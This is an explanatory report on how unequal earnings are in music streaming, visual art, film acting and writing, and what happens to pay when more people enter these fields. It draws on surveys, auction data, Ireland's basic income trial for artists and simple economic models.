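Spotify's figures are for royalties generated, which go to rights holders, such as record labels and music publishers, before musicians are paid. Suppose a four-piece band generates $1 million. In Britain, about three-quarters of royalties are for the recording and the rest are for the song. The CMA found that artists' average royalty rate in major-label deals was 23.3% in 2021. At that rate, the band would get about $175,000 of the $750,000 for the recording, or $44,000 per member, before paying a manager. If the members wrote the songs, they would also get part of the other $250,000.

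The label may keep even the $175,000, because bands usually have to repay their advance and other costs from royalties before they receive any. Connolly and Krueger quote Jacob Slichter, the drummer of the band Semisonic, who wrote that a band could sell millions of records and still never finish repaying its label. Artists who release their own music keep much more of each dollar, but they have to pay for the recording and find listeners themselves.

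The CMA estimated that an artist could expect to earn about £12,000 from 12 million UK streams in 2021. Fewer than 1% of artists had that many streams.

### Did cheap distribution spread the listening?

In 2004, the journalist Chris Anderson predicted that the internet would shift sales from hits to a "long tail" of obscure products. A record shop has to fill its limited shelves with albums that sell, but an online service can offer everything. If limited shelf space kept people listening to the same few stars, removing the limit should have spread their listening over many more artists.

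Streaming services do offer nearly everything. Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026), from a company that compiles data for the music charts, counts 253 million tracks:

| Streams worldwide in 2025 | Number of tracks | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 million | 12,300 | At least 19% |
| 1 million to 50 million | 541,000 | 49.4% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | About 29 million | Less than a third |
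| 1,000 or fewer | 224 million | Less than 1% |

The first and last shares are calculated from the stream limits of each tier. Even if all 224 million tracks in the bottom group had as many streams as their tier allows, they would total only about 48 billion of the 5.1 trillion streams. Nearly half of all tracks had ten streams or fewer. The top 0.2% of tracks received at least 68% of streams.

Anderson's prediction is more accurate about how many artists have an audience than about what share of listening they get. Around 29 million tracks had more than 1,000 streams, far more than any shop could have stocked. More than 80% of the artists who generated $1 million on Spotify never had a song in its daily global top 50, which suggests that an artist can do well without a worldwide hit. Most of the 541,000 tracks in the second row are not famous, but together they had more streams than the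 12,300 biggest tracks could have had.

Streaming services' unlimited catalogues have given many more musicians a small audience, but there is little sign that they have reduced the stars' share. In the Intellectual Property Office's data, the top 1% of tracks always had between 75% and 80% of streams from 2016 to 2020. A proper test would compare listening today with listening in the CD era, but the Office found that comparable data from that time were hard to get, and its own series begins in 2014, when streaming was already well under way.

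New musicians also have to compete with old recordings, which stay available. A popular recording can keep its listeners for decades, while a town's piano teachers eventually retire and make room for new ones. Luminate found that songs up to 18 months old had 334 billion of the 1.4 trillion American audio streams in 2025, or about 24%. Fleetwood Mac's "Dreams", released in 1977, was the 28th most-streamed song of the year.

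### Would different payout rules help?

Streaming services usually divide a pot of money among artists rather than paying a fixed amount per stream. Under this system, known as **pro-rata** payout, an artist with 1% of a service's streams in a month gets 1% of that month's royalties, as the media scholar Robert Prey explains in the Oxford Internet Institute's *How streaming affects musicians, and what they can do about it*. Prey adds that new uploads reduce the amount paid per stream, but they do so only if people play them and total listening rises as a result.

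Under the main alternative, **user-centric** payout, the service divides each subscriber's money among the artists that subscriber played. Suppose Maya and Tom each contribute $10 in royalties. Maya plays a pop star 900 times, and Tom plays a folk singer 100 times. The star has 90% of the streams, so pro-rata payout gives the star $18 and the folk singer $2, and most of Tom's money goes to someone he never listens to. With user-centric payout, each artist gets $10.

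The change would have the opposite effect if Maya played the folk singer and Tom played the star. The folk singer would then get $18 under pro-rata payout and only $10 under user-centric payout. User-centric payout makes earnings more equal only if heavy listeners tend to prefer stars and light listeners tend to prefer lesser-known artists. User-centric payout would also stop someone from collecting more than their own subscription fee by playing their own songs all day.

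Neither system changes the total paid out, which limits what any payout rule can do for the typical musician. If Spotify took the entire $2 billion or so from its top 80 artists and divided it equally among 250,000 professional and aspiring artists, each would generate an extra $8,000 a year before labels took their share. Divided among all 13 million uploaders, it would be about $150 each. User-centric payout would redistribute far less than $2 billion, because fans of the top artists would still be paying those artists.

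### What does a typical musician earn?

Recordings are only a small part of most musicians' income. The Intellectual Property Office's study included a survey of 708 British musicians who had earned money from music at some point, and live performance and teaching were the main ways they made a living from it. These are their earnings from music in 2019, before the pandemic closed venues:

| Earnings from music in 2019 | Share of musicians |
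|---|---|
| £5,000 or less | 37% |
| Less than £10,000 | 47% |
| £20,000 or less | 62% |

The median was therefore between £10,000 and £20,000. Some of these people had other jobs and may not have wanted a full-time career in music. But among those who made their living entirely from music, 43% earned £20,000 or less, and 64% earned £30,000 or less.

Musicians signed to a major label reported a median income of £51,816, compared with £12,944 for those who released their own music. Labels increasingly sign artists who already have a following, so the contract may not explain the whole gap. Among musicians who had been earning money from music since before 2015, when streaming became mainstream, 40% said their overall income had risen and 32% said it had fallen.

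The survey did not use a random sample. The Intellectual Property Office recruited 400 people through commercial survey panels and the other 308 through music organisations and online networks, which probably missed many people who had given up music. Surveys like this can also easily miss the biggest stars, but that hardly affects the median.

Krueger reports a 2018 survey of 1,227 US musicians who were earning a living from music or trying to. Among those with any income from live performance, the median such income was $10,000 a year in jazz, blues and country, $7,000 in pop and $5,000 in classical music. About 62% of the sample were clients of MusiCares, a charity that helps musicians in difficulty, so these figures are probably too low for the profession as a whole.

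Prey describes a more recent survey of almost 1,200 musicians in Brazil, Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria and South Korea. Few were happy with their streaming royalties. Lower-paid musicians tended to consider streaming more important to their careers than better-paid ones did. Prey thinks this is because the better-paid musicians, many of whom had started before streaming became dominant, had learned to earn money in several ways.

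## How are earnings spread in visual art, acting and writing?

Prices for paintings are extremely unequal, even though a painter can't reach an enormous audience with an original canvas the way a few musicians can with recordings and stadium shows. A canvas hangs in one place and has one owner at a time, so it lacks the joint consumption that Rosen's theory relies on. Artprice's *The Art Market in 2025*, an annual analysis of public auctions, counts 867,150 works that sold for a total of $11.11 billion. The mean price was about $12,800, but the median was below $1,000, since roughly 60% of the works sold for less than that. Only 1,347 works, about one in 640, reached $1 million.

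### Rich buyers instead of large audiences

Suppose a painter sells 20 canvases a year through a dealer who keeps half the price. She receives $20,000 if each canvas sells for $2,000, and $2 million if each sells for $200,000, with the same number of buyers. Her income depends on how much each buyer will pay, whereas a recording artist's depends mostly on how many people listen.

Two keen bidders are enough to push up the price of a painting at auction. If one collector would pay up to $40 million, another up to $35 million and everyone else $5,000, the painting sells for a little over $35 million. A novelist with two equally rich and devoted readers would earn only the royalties on two books from them.

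If painters' earnings depend on buyers' wealth as much as entertainers' earnings depend on audience size, art prices should rise when the rich get richer. In *Art and Money* (2011), William Goetzmann, Luc Renneboog and Christophe Spaenjers found that art prices and the incomes of the highest earners moved together over the long run.

The top of the market also rises and falls with the buying and selling of a small number of wealthy people, in ways that talent can't explain. McAndrew (2026), in *The Art Basel and UBS Art Market Report 2026*, finds that works priced above $1 million made up less than 0.5% of the fine art lots sold at auction in 2025 and 54% of their value. Their share of value was 35% in 2009, when owners of expensive works held them back during the financial crisis, and 61% in 2022. Between 2022 and 2024, sales of works above $10 million fell by 67%, while sales of works below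 $50,000 fell by 2%.

### What a name is worth

For decades, the most famous artwork in Berlin was *The Man with the Golden Helmet*, which experts believed Rembrandt had painted. In the 1980s, evidence emerged that it was by someone else. The painting then lost much of its artistic and economic value, although it had not changed (Fraiberger et al., 2018, *Quantifying Reputation and Success in Art*).

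A collector who wants a Rembrandt won't accept an equally beautiful painting by an unknown pupil. This is a very strong form of imperfect substitution, based on the artist's name rather than visible quality. Cheap copies do little harm to originals for the same reason. A poster of Monet's water lilies costs a few dollars, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to own a Monet.

An artist's name is valuable partly because of the kind of fame Adler described, and partly because it affects resale. Someone who spends $10 million on a painting usually wants to be able to sell it again, so she has to consider which artists other rich people will want in 20 years. That gives her a reason to choose an established name even if she prefers another artist's work.

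### How artists get a reputation

Few buyers feel able to judge an unknown artist themselves, so they look at where the artist has exhibited. Fraiberger and colleagues studied this process in the careers of 496,354 artists between 1980 and 2016. The data came from Magnus, a company run by one of the authors, and included about 498,000 gallery exhibitions and 290,000 museum exhibitions in 143 countries. Slightly more than half the artists had only one recorded show.

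The researchers measured the prestige of galleries and museums by building a network of them. They linked one institution to another whenever an artist exhibited at the first and later at the second, and gave the link more weight if many artists had made that move. They then calculated each institution's eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions connected to others that also score highly. A small gallery whose artists often go on to the Museum of Modern Art can therefore outrank a larger one whose artists go on to venues with few such connections.

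The ranking did not use prices, but highly ranked institutions tended to show artists whose work sold for the most. It also agreed well with the grades experts had given 9,392 of the institutions. Major European and North American museums and galleries that repeatedly showed the same artists were at the centre of the network. The link between the Museum of Modern Art and the Guggenheim was 33 times stronger than it would have been if artists had moved at random.

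Fraiberger and colleagues then grouped artists by the average prestige of their first five exhibitions. Those in the "high" group had started in the top 20% of institutions, and those in the "low" group in the bottom 40%:

| | High-prestige start | Low-prestige start |
|---|---|---|
| Still exhibiting ten years after the fifth show | 39% | 14% |
| In the top 20% of institutions at the end of the recorded career | 58.6% | 10.2% |
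| Exhibitions outside the artist's home country | 49% | 37% |
| Average of artists' highest gallery prices | $193,064 | $40,476 |

The second row covers only artists born between 1950 and 1990 who had at least ten exhibitions, so it leaves out the many who gave up early. Of the 4,058 in this group who started at the top, only about eight (0.2%) ended in the bottom 40%, while 240 who started at the bottom reached the top.

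An artist's past exhibitions seem to matter as well as her current gallery. A model in which each artist's next venue depended only on her current one predicted that everyone would drift towards institutions of middling prestige, which didn't happen. When the model also included her past exhibitions, it reproduced the real pattern from the first five shows alone. An artist whose past shows put her in the top tenth for reputation was 42 times as likely to exhibit next at a high-prestige institution as at a low-prestige one. For an artist in the bottom tenth, a low-prestige institution was 17 times as likely as a high-prestige one.

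### Does this mean that talent is irrelevant?

Curators at prestigious galleries may be good at spotting ability, in which case the artists they choose would do better even if they had first shown elsewhere.

Artists who start at top galleries could be more likely to have long careers even if the galleries have no effect on them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new artists are gifted, and top galleries choose 100 newcomers, 80 of them gifted. That leaves 120 gifted artists among the other 900. Wherever they start, gifted artists have a 60% chance of a long career and the others have a 10% chance. Half of those who started at top galleries will then have long careers, compared with about 17% of the rest. This threefold gap is slightly larger than the one Fraiberger and colleagues found.

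The best evidence against a purely talent-based explanation is geographical. Fraiberger and colleagues expected talent to be unrelated to an artist's country of origin, but artists from countries with poor access to the network usually started and ended their careers at low-prestige institutions. Some gifted people are almost certainly missing out on prestigious careers. Curators may still be judging ability, though, because countries also differ in their art schools and in how many families can afford to support a young painter.

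The 240 artists who rose from the bottom held about 70% of their first five exhibitions at different institutions, compared with 49% for those who stayed at the bottom, and the institutions varied more in prestige. Nearly all of them broke through early, within ten years. Trying many galleries may have helped them, or more galleries may have wanted them because they were better artists.

Fraiberger and colleagues suggest using lotteries to give some overlooked artists a show at a prestigious venue. Such a lottery would also be a good experiment because it would separate the effect of the opportunity from the artist's ability, as the random playing order does at the piano competition in Brussels.

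### A gallery's few profitable artists

Sales are also concentrated within individual galleries. The dealers in McAndrew's survey represented an average of 32 artists each in 2025. On average, a dealer's best-selling artist accounted for a third of sales, and the top three accounted for 58%. At those averages, the best-selling artist brings in roughly 23 times as much as the average artist outside the top three.

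McAndrew writes that galleries use profits from their successful artists to support others who don't yet have many buyers. This partly solves the problem Terviö identified, since the gallery pays for newcomers' trials when they can't pay themselves. It also creates the risk he described, that a larger gallery will lure an artist away once she is successful. Small galleries have the most to lose, because their top three artists account for 65% of sales, compared with 48% at galleries with sales above $10 million.

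Artists can also sell without a gallery, and more of them are doing so. In surveys of wealthy collectors that McAndrew cites, the share of spending that went directly to artists rose from 10% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. Some dealers complained that collectors discover an artist in the gallery and then buy from the studio. If so, the artist keeps more of the money but still relies on the gallery to introduce her to buyers.

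### Auction records are not artists' incomes

Auctions provide the best data on art prices, but the money mostly goes to collectors selling works they own, and many of the artists are dead. Il Sole 24 Ore's *More artists, but bids converge on just a handful of names* (2026) covers the 150 artists with the highest auction sales in the first half of 2026. The top ten had $1.785 billion of the group's $4.3 billion, or 41.5%, and Picasso alone had 8.1%. None of the artists it names at the top of the market, including Rothko, Warhol and Monet, is alive.

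McAndrew's figures for artists born after 1910 are closer to the market a living painter faces. Among these artists, the top 20 accounted for 36% of auction sales by value in 2025, and the top five for 16%. Living artists made 57% of the works sold, but those works accounted for only 39% of the value. Five living artists, including David Hockney and Yayoi Kusama, accounted for 18% of the value of living artists' sales.

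Young stars can also lose popularity quickly. In 2021, during a boom that included digital art sold as NFTs, works less than 20 years old made up 34% of auction sales in this part of the market. By 2025, their share had fallen to 19%, and the number that sold for more than $10 million had fallen from 21 to three.

CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, surveyed British visual artists in 2024 for DACS, an artists' rights society, and found median earnings of about £12,500 a year. The figure is approximate because artists chose whether to respond, but that is very unlikely to explain the gap between the typical artist and those in the auction rankings.

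### Do film stars cause hits?

Films sell as copies, so audiences can be large and Rosen's theory applies more directly. In *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry* (1999), Arthur De Vany and David Walls studied just over 2,000 films released between 1984 and 1996. Near the top, box-office revenue followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent between 1 and 2. In that range the mean is finite, but the variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite. As the sample grows, it eventually includes a film that earned so much more than the rest that the variance rises again. De Vany and Walls concluded that nobody can forecast a film's revenue with useful precision.

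Suppose the exponent is 1.5 and the least successful film earns $10 million. Half of films then earn less than about $16 million, while the mean is $30 million. About 81% of films earn less than the mean, so a studio that plans on earning the mean will usually fall short.

This makes it hard to tell what a star is worth. Suppose hiring a particular actress raises any film's revenue by 20%, which adds $6 million on average. A studio that pays her $6 million breaks even in the long run, but she adds more than that only to films that would have earned over $30 million without her. The studio loses money on her about four times out of five and makes it back on rare hits. De Vany and Walls called this the "curse of the superstar" in a 2004 paper.

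Films with stars earn more on average than other films, but studios also give them bigger budgets and open them in more cinemas, and stars can choose the better scripts. De Vany and Walls think success depends mainly on what early viewers tell other people, which no star can control. Similarly, early downloads in the Music Lab experiment influenced later listeners.

In *The Power of Stars* (2007), Anita Elberse separated a star's effect on a film's revenue from that of the rest of the film. She used the Hollywood Stock Exchange, an online game in which people trade on how much films will earn. When a studio announces that an actor has joined or left a film, the script and subject stay the same, so a change in the film's price reflects how much traders think the actor affects its earnings. Across more than 1,200 casting announcements, the average effect on expected box-office revenue was about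 $3 million. Traders believed stars made some difference, though they may have been wrong.

A star can raise a film's revenue without raising the studio's profit. In *Information, Blockbusters, and Stars* (1999), S. Abraham Ravid found no sign that stars made films more profitable once he accounted for other differences. We would expect this if stars charge roughly as much as the revenue they add. Film stars would then be more like Rosen's singer, who keeps the gains from her popularity, than the interchangeable performers in Koenig's model, whose employers keep most of the gains.

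### How many actors earn enough for health cover?

A hit film can make its lead actor rich, while the actor who plays a waiter reaches the same audience for a day's pay. In *Quantifying and predicting success in show business*, Williams, Lacasa and Latora (2019) analysed a large film and television database and found that about two in three actors had careers lasting a single year. Jobs also went disproportionately to people who had already had many.

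No public source gives the full distribution of American screen actors' earnings, but the health plan rules of their union, SAG-AFTRA, provide one point on it. The union represents about 160,000 performers and media professionals, according to The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA reportedly drops thousands of entertainers*. To qualify for health coverage through work in 2026, a member had to earn at least $28,090 in a year from union jobs or work 108 days, according to SAG-AFTRA Health Plan's *Earned Eligibility*. The earnings threshold rises by 3% a year and reaches $31,616 in 2030.

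Most SAG-AFTRA members don't meet the earnings threshold for the union's health plan. Patton (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Launches Universal Healthcare Group to Lobby for Affordable Member Plans*, quotes the union's president, Sean Astin, as saying that "a substantial majority of our members do not qualify", though he didn't give a number. During the 2023 actors' strike, union representatives said about 86% of members fell short of the threshold, which was then $26,470. Hudson (2026), in *Hollywood Actors Losing Health Insurance Make Desperate Public Pleas*, attributes a figure of about 90% to the trade magazine *Variety*. Hudson's article gives a 2030 threshold about $900 higher than the plan's own, so its numbers need some caution. If the true share is between 86% and 90%, roughly 16,000 to 22,000 members qualify.

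Reaching the threshold takes relatively few days of work. Hudson gives a minimum rate of $1,283 a day for a speaking role in a production with a budget of $2 million or more. At that rate, an actor would reach it in 22 days of work a year. On the lowest-budget productions, which pay as little as $256 a day, it would take 110 days. For most actors, then, the difficulty is getting hired often enough.

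Work has also become scarcer. The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA's health insurance situation so rough now* describes fewer productions filming around Los Angeles, with fewer jobs and shorter shoots. In *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance*, Fuster (2026) reports that Astin told members that "no agreement can make studios produce more or make audiences watch".

These figures don't show that nine in ten actors are poor, because the union's members include broadcasters and some people who stopped looking for acting work long ago. An actor who earns $60,000 from theatre and teaching would also miss the threshold, because neither counts towards it. In November 2026 the union began removing members at least 18 months behind on their dues, The A.V. Club reports. The removals could raise the share of members who qualify even if no actor earns more.

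### What do writers earn?

A novel is as easy to copy as a song, and its author's name can matter as much as a painter's. In 2013 J. K. Rowling published a detective story, *The Cuckoo's Calling*, as Robert Galbraith, a supposed first-time novelist. It received good reviews and sold about 1,500 hardback copies in Britain before a newspaper revealed who had written it. The same book then went to the top of the bestseller lists. Readers had good reason to trust Rowling, since many of them had loved her earlier books, but an unknown author of the same novel would probably have needed another job to make a living.

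Amy Thomas, Michele Battisti and Martin Kretschmer sent a questionnaire to about 60,000 members of a British society that collects payments for writers. Their report, *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022*, found that people who spent at least half of their working time on writing earned a median of £7,000 a year from it, down from £12,330 in 2006, before adjusting for inflation. Only 19% of this group earned all their income from writing.

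The survey drew 2,759 replies, a response rate of less than 5%. The people who replied may have been unusually unhappy about their pay or unusually committed to writing, and the replies alone are not enough to tell.

The survey estimated that the top 10% of authors received 47% of earnings. Like the survey of British musicians, this one probably missed the biggest stars, which affects the top share far more than the median. Suppose 1,000 writers earn £10 million between them, and the top 100 receive 47% of it. If the survey had also reached one novelist who made £10 million, the top 10%'s share would have been about 73%. A survey of the same society's members in 2018 put the top 10%'s share at about 70%. The difference is probably due more to who answered, and how the researchers counted them, than to any real move towards equality.

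The Authors Guild, a professional body for writers in the United States, surveyed 5,699 published authors about their income in 2022. Full-time authors had a median of $20,000 from books and related work such as teaching and journalism, half of it from books. For all authors, including part-timers, the median was $5,000. The survey has no meaningful response rate because the Guild distributed it through many writers' organisations and nobody knows how many people received it.

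The gap between $20,000 and $5,000 comes entirely from who is counted as an author. The $5,000 figure covers all authors, including people like a retired teacher who wrote one book of local history and never expected to live on it. The $20,000 figure covers only full-time authors, so it leaves out people who wanted to write full-time but couldn't afford to. If 100 people try to become novelists and 80 of them give up and take office jobs, the median full-time novelist is one of the 20 most successful. The full-time figure is therefore too optimistic for someone deciding whether to try, though the all-authors figure is probably too pessimistic if they plan to write every day.

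### The three fields compared

| | Visual art | Acting | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people sell | Originals and small editions | A performance that producers sell as copies, or live theatre | Copies of a text, or work for one client |
| What limits scale | The artist's time and the wealth of buyers | The number of roles; for stars, the size of the film's audience | Readers' time and the language of the text |
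| Typical income | Median about £12,500 (UK, 2024) | Less than $28,090 a year from union work for most US union members (2026) | Median £7,000 for those who write at least half their working time (UK, 2022) |
| Top share | Top 20 artists born after 1910: 36% of auction value (2025) | No reliable figure | Top 10% of authors: 47% of earnings (UK, 2022) |
| Quality of the data | Good for auction prices, weak for incomes | One reliable threshold, but an uncertain share above it | Very low response, and probably no major stars |

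The top shares measure different things, so they can't tell us which field is the most unequal. The incomes aren't directly comparable either, since the actors' figure is a ceiling for most members rather than a median. But in all three fields, most of the people counted earn less from their art than they would from an ordinary full-time job. (Why they accept this is a separate question.)

### Which causes of inequality depend on copying?

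The largest audiences depend on copying. Without it, Rowling could tell her stories only to people in the same room, and many other storytellers would have work. Copying also means that living authors face more competition from dead ones, just as musicians face more competition from old recordings. Old paintings stay on the market too, but only one collector at a time can own a particular Monet, so the others have to buy something else.

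Wealthy buyers, famous names and gatekeepers can make earnings unequal even without any copying. Gatekeepers include curators who give a painter her first show and casting directors who prefer actors they have hired before. These causes strengthen one another, because a museum exhibition adds to an artist's fame and fame attracts richer buyers.

So moving into work that can't be copied protects people from only part of the superstar effect. A painter who sells to billionaires is in a market as unequal as any in music. Another painter might do portraits of families' dogs for $300 each and finish 150 a year, earning $45,000 before costs. If she becomes the best-known dog painter in the county, she may be able to charge $600, but her customers can't pay $600,000 and don't plan to resell the picture, so dog painting is as unlikely as piano teaching to produce stars.

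## What happens to pay when many more people enter?

Most of the painters, actors and writers in these income figures chose their field, and many could have earned more doing something else. Office workers who turned to the arts because nobody would hire them for other work might enjoy artistic work less, and they would probably lack a decent second job. Today's artists are therefore only a partial guide to how these newcomers would fare, though they do show why so many people enter a field that pays most of them badly.

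### Why do so many people enter already?

Adam Smith thought people overrate their luck. In the chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* that discusses opera singers, he pointed out that anyone who bought every ticket in a lottery would certainly lose money, yet people keep buying tickets. He thought young people choose careers in much the same way. A shoemaker's apprentice will almost certainly learn to make shoes, but Smith put the odds against a law student ever making a living from law at twenty to one or worse. If law were a fair lottery, the one who succeeded would earn everything the other twenty had failed to earn. Smith believed lawyers as a group earned far less than that. People studied law anyway, he wrote, because they wanted the reputation and trusted their own ability and good fortune.

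Overconfidence and love of the work should have different effects later on. People who overrated their chances should leave once they find out how they compare with others, while people who love the work should stay even if it pays badly. There are signs of both in the arts. Many screen actors and visual artists leave early. (This doesn't prove that they were overconfident. Someone can sensibly try a long shot for a year and then give up.)

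Artists who stay in the field seem to like their work. Noonan and Woronkowicz (2026), in *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model*, cite two 2013 studies in which artists reported higher job satisfaction than other workers, even after the researchers accounted for income, hours and personality. But surveys of working artists miss the people who tried art, disliked the life and left. Artists who like their work can also still be unhappy overall. Among about 1,000 Irish artists and arts workers, 74% had felt depressed or downhearted in the previous four weeks, compared with 32% of the general population.

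### Working elsewhere to pay for art

Economists usually assume that people dislike work and do it for the money. In 1994 the Australian economist David Throsby proposed that artists are different, because they enjoy making art and do other jobs mainly to pay for it. In his **work-preference model**, an artist divides a fixed amount of working time between art and other work. She chooses L, the share of her time that goes to art, to maximise

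U(x, L), subject to px = wL + v(1 − L)

Here x is what she consumes and p is its price. She would earn w by working full-time at art and v by working full-time at something else. The other work pays better, so v is larger than w. But art appears twice, as a source of income and as something she values for its own sake. She also needs a minimum income to live on.

Take a sculptor who can work 2,000 hours a year and needs $30,000. Sculpture earns her $10 an hour, so she can't live on it even if she works full-time. She can also get work as a bookkeeper at $25 an hour. If she wants as much time for sculpture as possible once she has her $30,000, this is how she divides the year:

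| Her situation | Hours of sculpture | Hours of other work |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping pays $25 an hour | 1,333 | 667 |
| Bookkeeping pays $30 an hour | 1,500 | 500 |
| Bookkeeping pays $25, and she also gets a grant of $10,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Bookkeeping work disappears, and the next-best job pays $18 | 750 | 1,250 |

In the second row, she does less bookkeeping because it pays more. The model in *A Model of Employment in the Arts* (Papandrea and Albon, 2004) can produce the same odd result. Real artists also want money for other things, so the effect is probably weaker than in the table. Noonan and Woronkowicz cite earlier research in which artists responded to financial incentives, though often only slightly.

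The last row matters most if machines take over office work. The sculptor's bookkeeping income was paying for her art, and without it she has to cut her studio time almost in half. Automation could therefore push some former bookkeepers into art while making it unaffordable for existing artists who rely on office jobs.

Second jobs like hers are common. Throsby and Katya Petetskaya surveyed professional artists in Australia and found an average gross income of A$54,500 in 2021–22. Of this, A$23,200 came from creative work, A$15,300 from related work, and A$16,000 from jobs outside the arts (Nicholson, *Creative work still doesn't pay the bills*, 2024). Artists spent an average of 73% of their artistic income on producing their work (InDaily Queensland, *Australian artists earn only $23,200 a year from their art*, 2024). If that share applied to the average creative income, about A$6,300 would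 be left.

Noonan and Woronkowicz surveyed 5,699 artists in New York State who had applied for income support, so the respondents were poorer than artists in general. They worked about 45 hours a week, with 20 spent on art, 10 on arts-related work such as teaching, and 15 on other jobs.

### What artists do with a secure income

Throsby's model predicts that artists with a secure income will spend more time on art rather than take more time off. Ireland tested this with its Basic Income for the Arts, a trial that ran from August 2022 to February 2026. The government randomly chose 2,000 artists and arts workers from about 8,200 eligible applicants and paid them €325 a week. A control group of about 1,000 received only €650 a year for completing surveys.

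Feldkircher and O'Donnell (2024), in *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)*, used difference-in-differences, the method Koenig applied to television. Recipients of the basic income cut their work outside the arts from 8.4 to 6.4 hours a week, while the control group increased theirs from 9.6 to 10.3, so the payment reduced outside work by an estimated 2.7 hours. Recipients also spent almost eight more hours a week on their creative practice than the control group. Less than half of that time went on making work, and the rest was mostly research, training and administration. After two years the gap had grown to 11 hours, according to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts*.

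The effect on earnings is less clear. The consultancy Alma Economics found that recipients' arts income rose by over €500 a month while their income from other work fell by about €280, according to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*. But RTÉ's *How Basic Income for the Arts scheme is a win for all* reports that recipients also spent €333 more a month on their art. That leaves about €167 of the extra arts income, which is less than the €280 drop in their other income.

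Recipients' extra 11 hours a week come to about 48 hours a month, so the €500 works out to roughly €10 an hour, or €3.50 after the extra spending. Novara Media's *Ireland’s Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success* reports that work outside the arts fell by 3.5 hours a week after two years, so the lost €280 works out to about €18 an hour. These estimates are rough and combine figures from different reports, but they suggest that recipients used the payment to swap better-paid work for worse-paid work they preferred, as Throsby's model predicts.

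Even the €500 may be too high, because the yearly totals in the government's summary imply a gain in arts income of about €300 a month per recipient. On those totals, the 2,000 recipients together earned only about €2.6 million more over three years from arts and other work combined. The government's headline return of €1.39 for every €1 spent depends mostly on the almost €80 million value that analysts put on recipients' improved wellbeing.

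*What happens when you give artists free money?* (Sanders and Piggott, 2026) describes the trial as very rigorous, partly because so few participants dropped out. But all the results rely on participants' own reports, and recipients had a reason to give answers that would help keep the scheme going. People also knew which group they were in before they completed the first survey, and 408 of those selected for the control group declined to take part, compared with 27 of those offered the payment.

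New York ran a similar scheme, paying $1,000 a month for 18 months to 2,400 artists chosen by weighted lottery. Noonan and Woronkowicz found that recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on art and 2.4 fewer on work outside the arts. They earned about $3,700 a year less from that other work, and the estimate for their arts earnings is too imprecise to show whether these rose or fell. Another evaluation, described by Washington University in St. Louis, found no reduction in other sources of income. The two countries' results agree on how artists spend their time, but there is little sign that a secure income raises earnings from art.

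The Irish results also can't show what would happen to the whole market. The payment had no effect on the price of recipients' commissions compared with the control group's. But if 2,000 artists doing more work had pushed down prices for everyone, the comparison would have missed it because both groups would have been affected equally. Alma Economics estimated that a permanent, larger scheme could raise artistic output by 22% and cut the average cost of art to buyers by between 9% and 25%, according to The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2025). If that cost is the price buyers pay, their total spending would end up between 8% lower and 11% higher, so artists might produce much more without earning more.

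Ireland has since made the scheme permanent, though each group of 2,000 recipients will get the payment for only three years. Baker's *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people applied and that the government had selected 1,247 by early December 2026. The government is waiting for the last appeals from rejected applicants before it fills the remaining places, and some artists won't be paid until 2027, according to The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026). The final report on the trial has not yet appeared.

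Sanders and Piggott suggest that the payments may lead more people to become artists. Applications have risen only slightly so far, from just over 9,000 in 2022. This small rise is weak evidence either way, because some artists say the new rules are stricter, and a one-in-five chance of three years' support is a poor reason to change careers.

### Why the surplus of artists persists

In most occupations, low pay and scarce work eventually drive enough people away for conditions to improve. *Artistic Labor Markets* (Menger, 2006) explains why this happens so slowly in the arts. Outside large subsidised organisations, producers now mostly hire people for a single film, show or recording. They don't pay artists between projects, so the artists carry much of the business risk, while a large pool of available artists gives producers more choice at no extra cost.

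An industry can add jobs while work becomes scarcer for each person in it. Suppose 1,000 actors share 100,000 days of work a year, or 100 days each. The industry expands by 20%, which attracts 500 more actors. There are now 120,000 days of work for 1,500 people, so the typical actor gets 80 days and is worse off.

Papandrea and Albon compare employment in the arts to the Harris–Todaro model, which economists developed to explain why people in poor countries keep moving to cities with high unemployment. If a city job pays twice as much as farming, people who care only about expected income will keep arriving until half of them have no job. Artists may similarly accept long periods without work for the chance of a good role, and they will accept even longer ones if they enjoy the work. In Ireland's control group, 66% of people had been unable to work in the arts at some point in the previous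 six months. The most common reasons included a lack of jobs or clients (38%) and low pay (33%). Most of them were still trying to make a career in the arts.

### When does the next person enter?

The general rule is that people keep entering until, for the last person to join,

expected income + value of enjoying the work = outside option

The people who love creative and performance work most usually enter it first. If other jobs disappear, people have worse alternatives, so entering becomes worthwhile even for those who like the work less or expect to earn less from it. Each new entrant makes it harder for the others to find work, so expected income falls until joining is no longer worthwhile for anyone else.

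The same rule worked in the opposite direction when television cut the earnings of local performers. Some of them left the field, presumably because they had better alternatives. If machines have taken those alternatives, the same fall in pay will drive out fewer people.

### Doubling the number of performers

Suppose 10,000 performers share $500 million a year, and 100 stars take half. Each star earns $2.5 million, and the other 9,900 average about $25,250. Then another 10,000 people enter, and the same 100 stars keep half of the money.

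If spending rises by only 20%, to $600 million, the stars earn $3 million each and everyone else earns about $15,100. If spending doubles along with the number of performers, the stars earn $5 million each and everyone else earns about $25,100, nearly the same as before. The stars gain in both cases because there are still only 100 of them.

This is what ordinary performers earn if the stars take a different share:

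| | Stars take 30% | Stars take 50% | Stars take 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 performers, $500 million | $35,400 | $25,250 | $15,200 |
| 20,000 performers, $500 million | $17,600 | $12,600 | $7,500 |
| 20,000 performers, $600 million | $21,100 | $15,100 | $9,000 |
| 20,000 performers, $1 billion | $35,200 | $25,100 | $15,100 |

The stars' share strongly affects how much ordinary performers earn, but as long as it stays the same, it doesn't affect the percentage change in their pay. If the number of performers doubles and spending rises by 20%, ordinary pay falls by about 40% in every column. Ordinary pay holds steady only if spending grows as fast as the number of performers.

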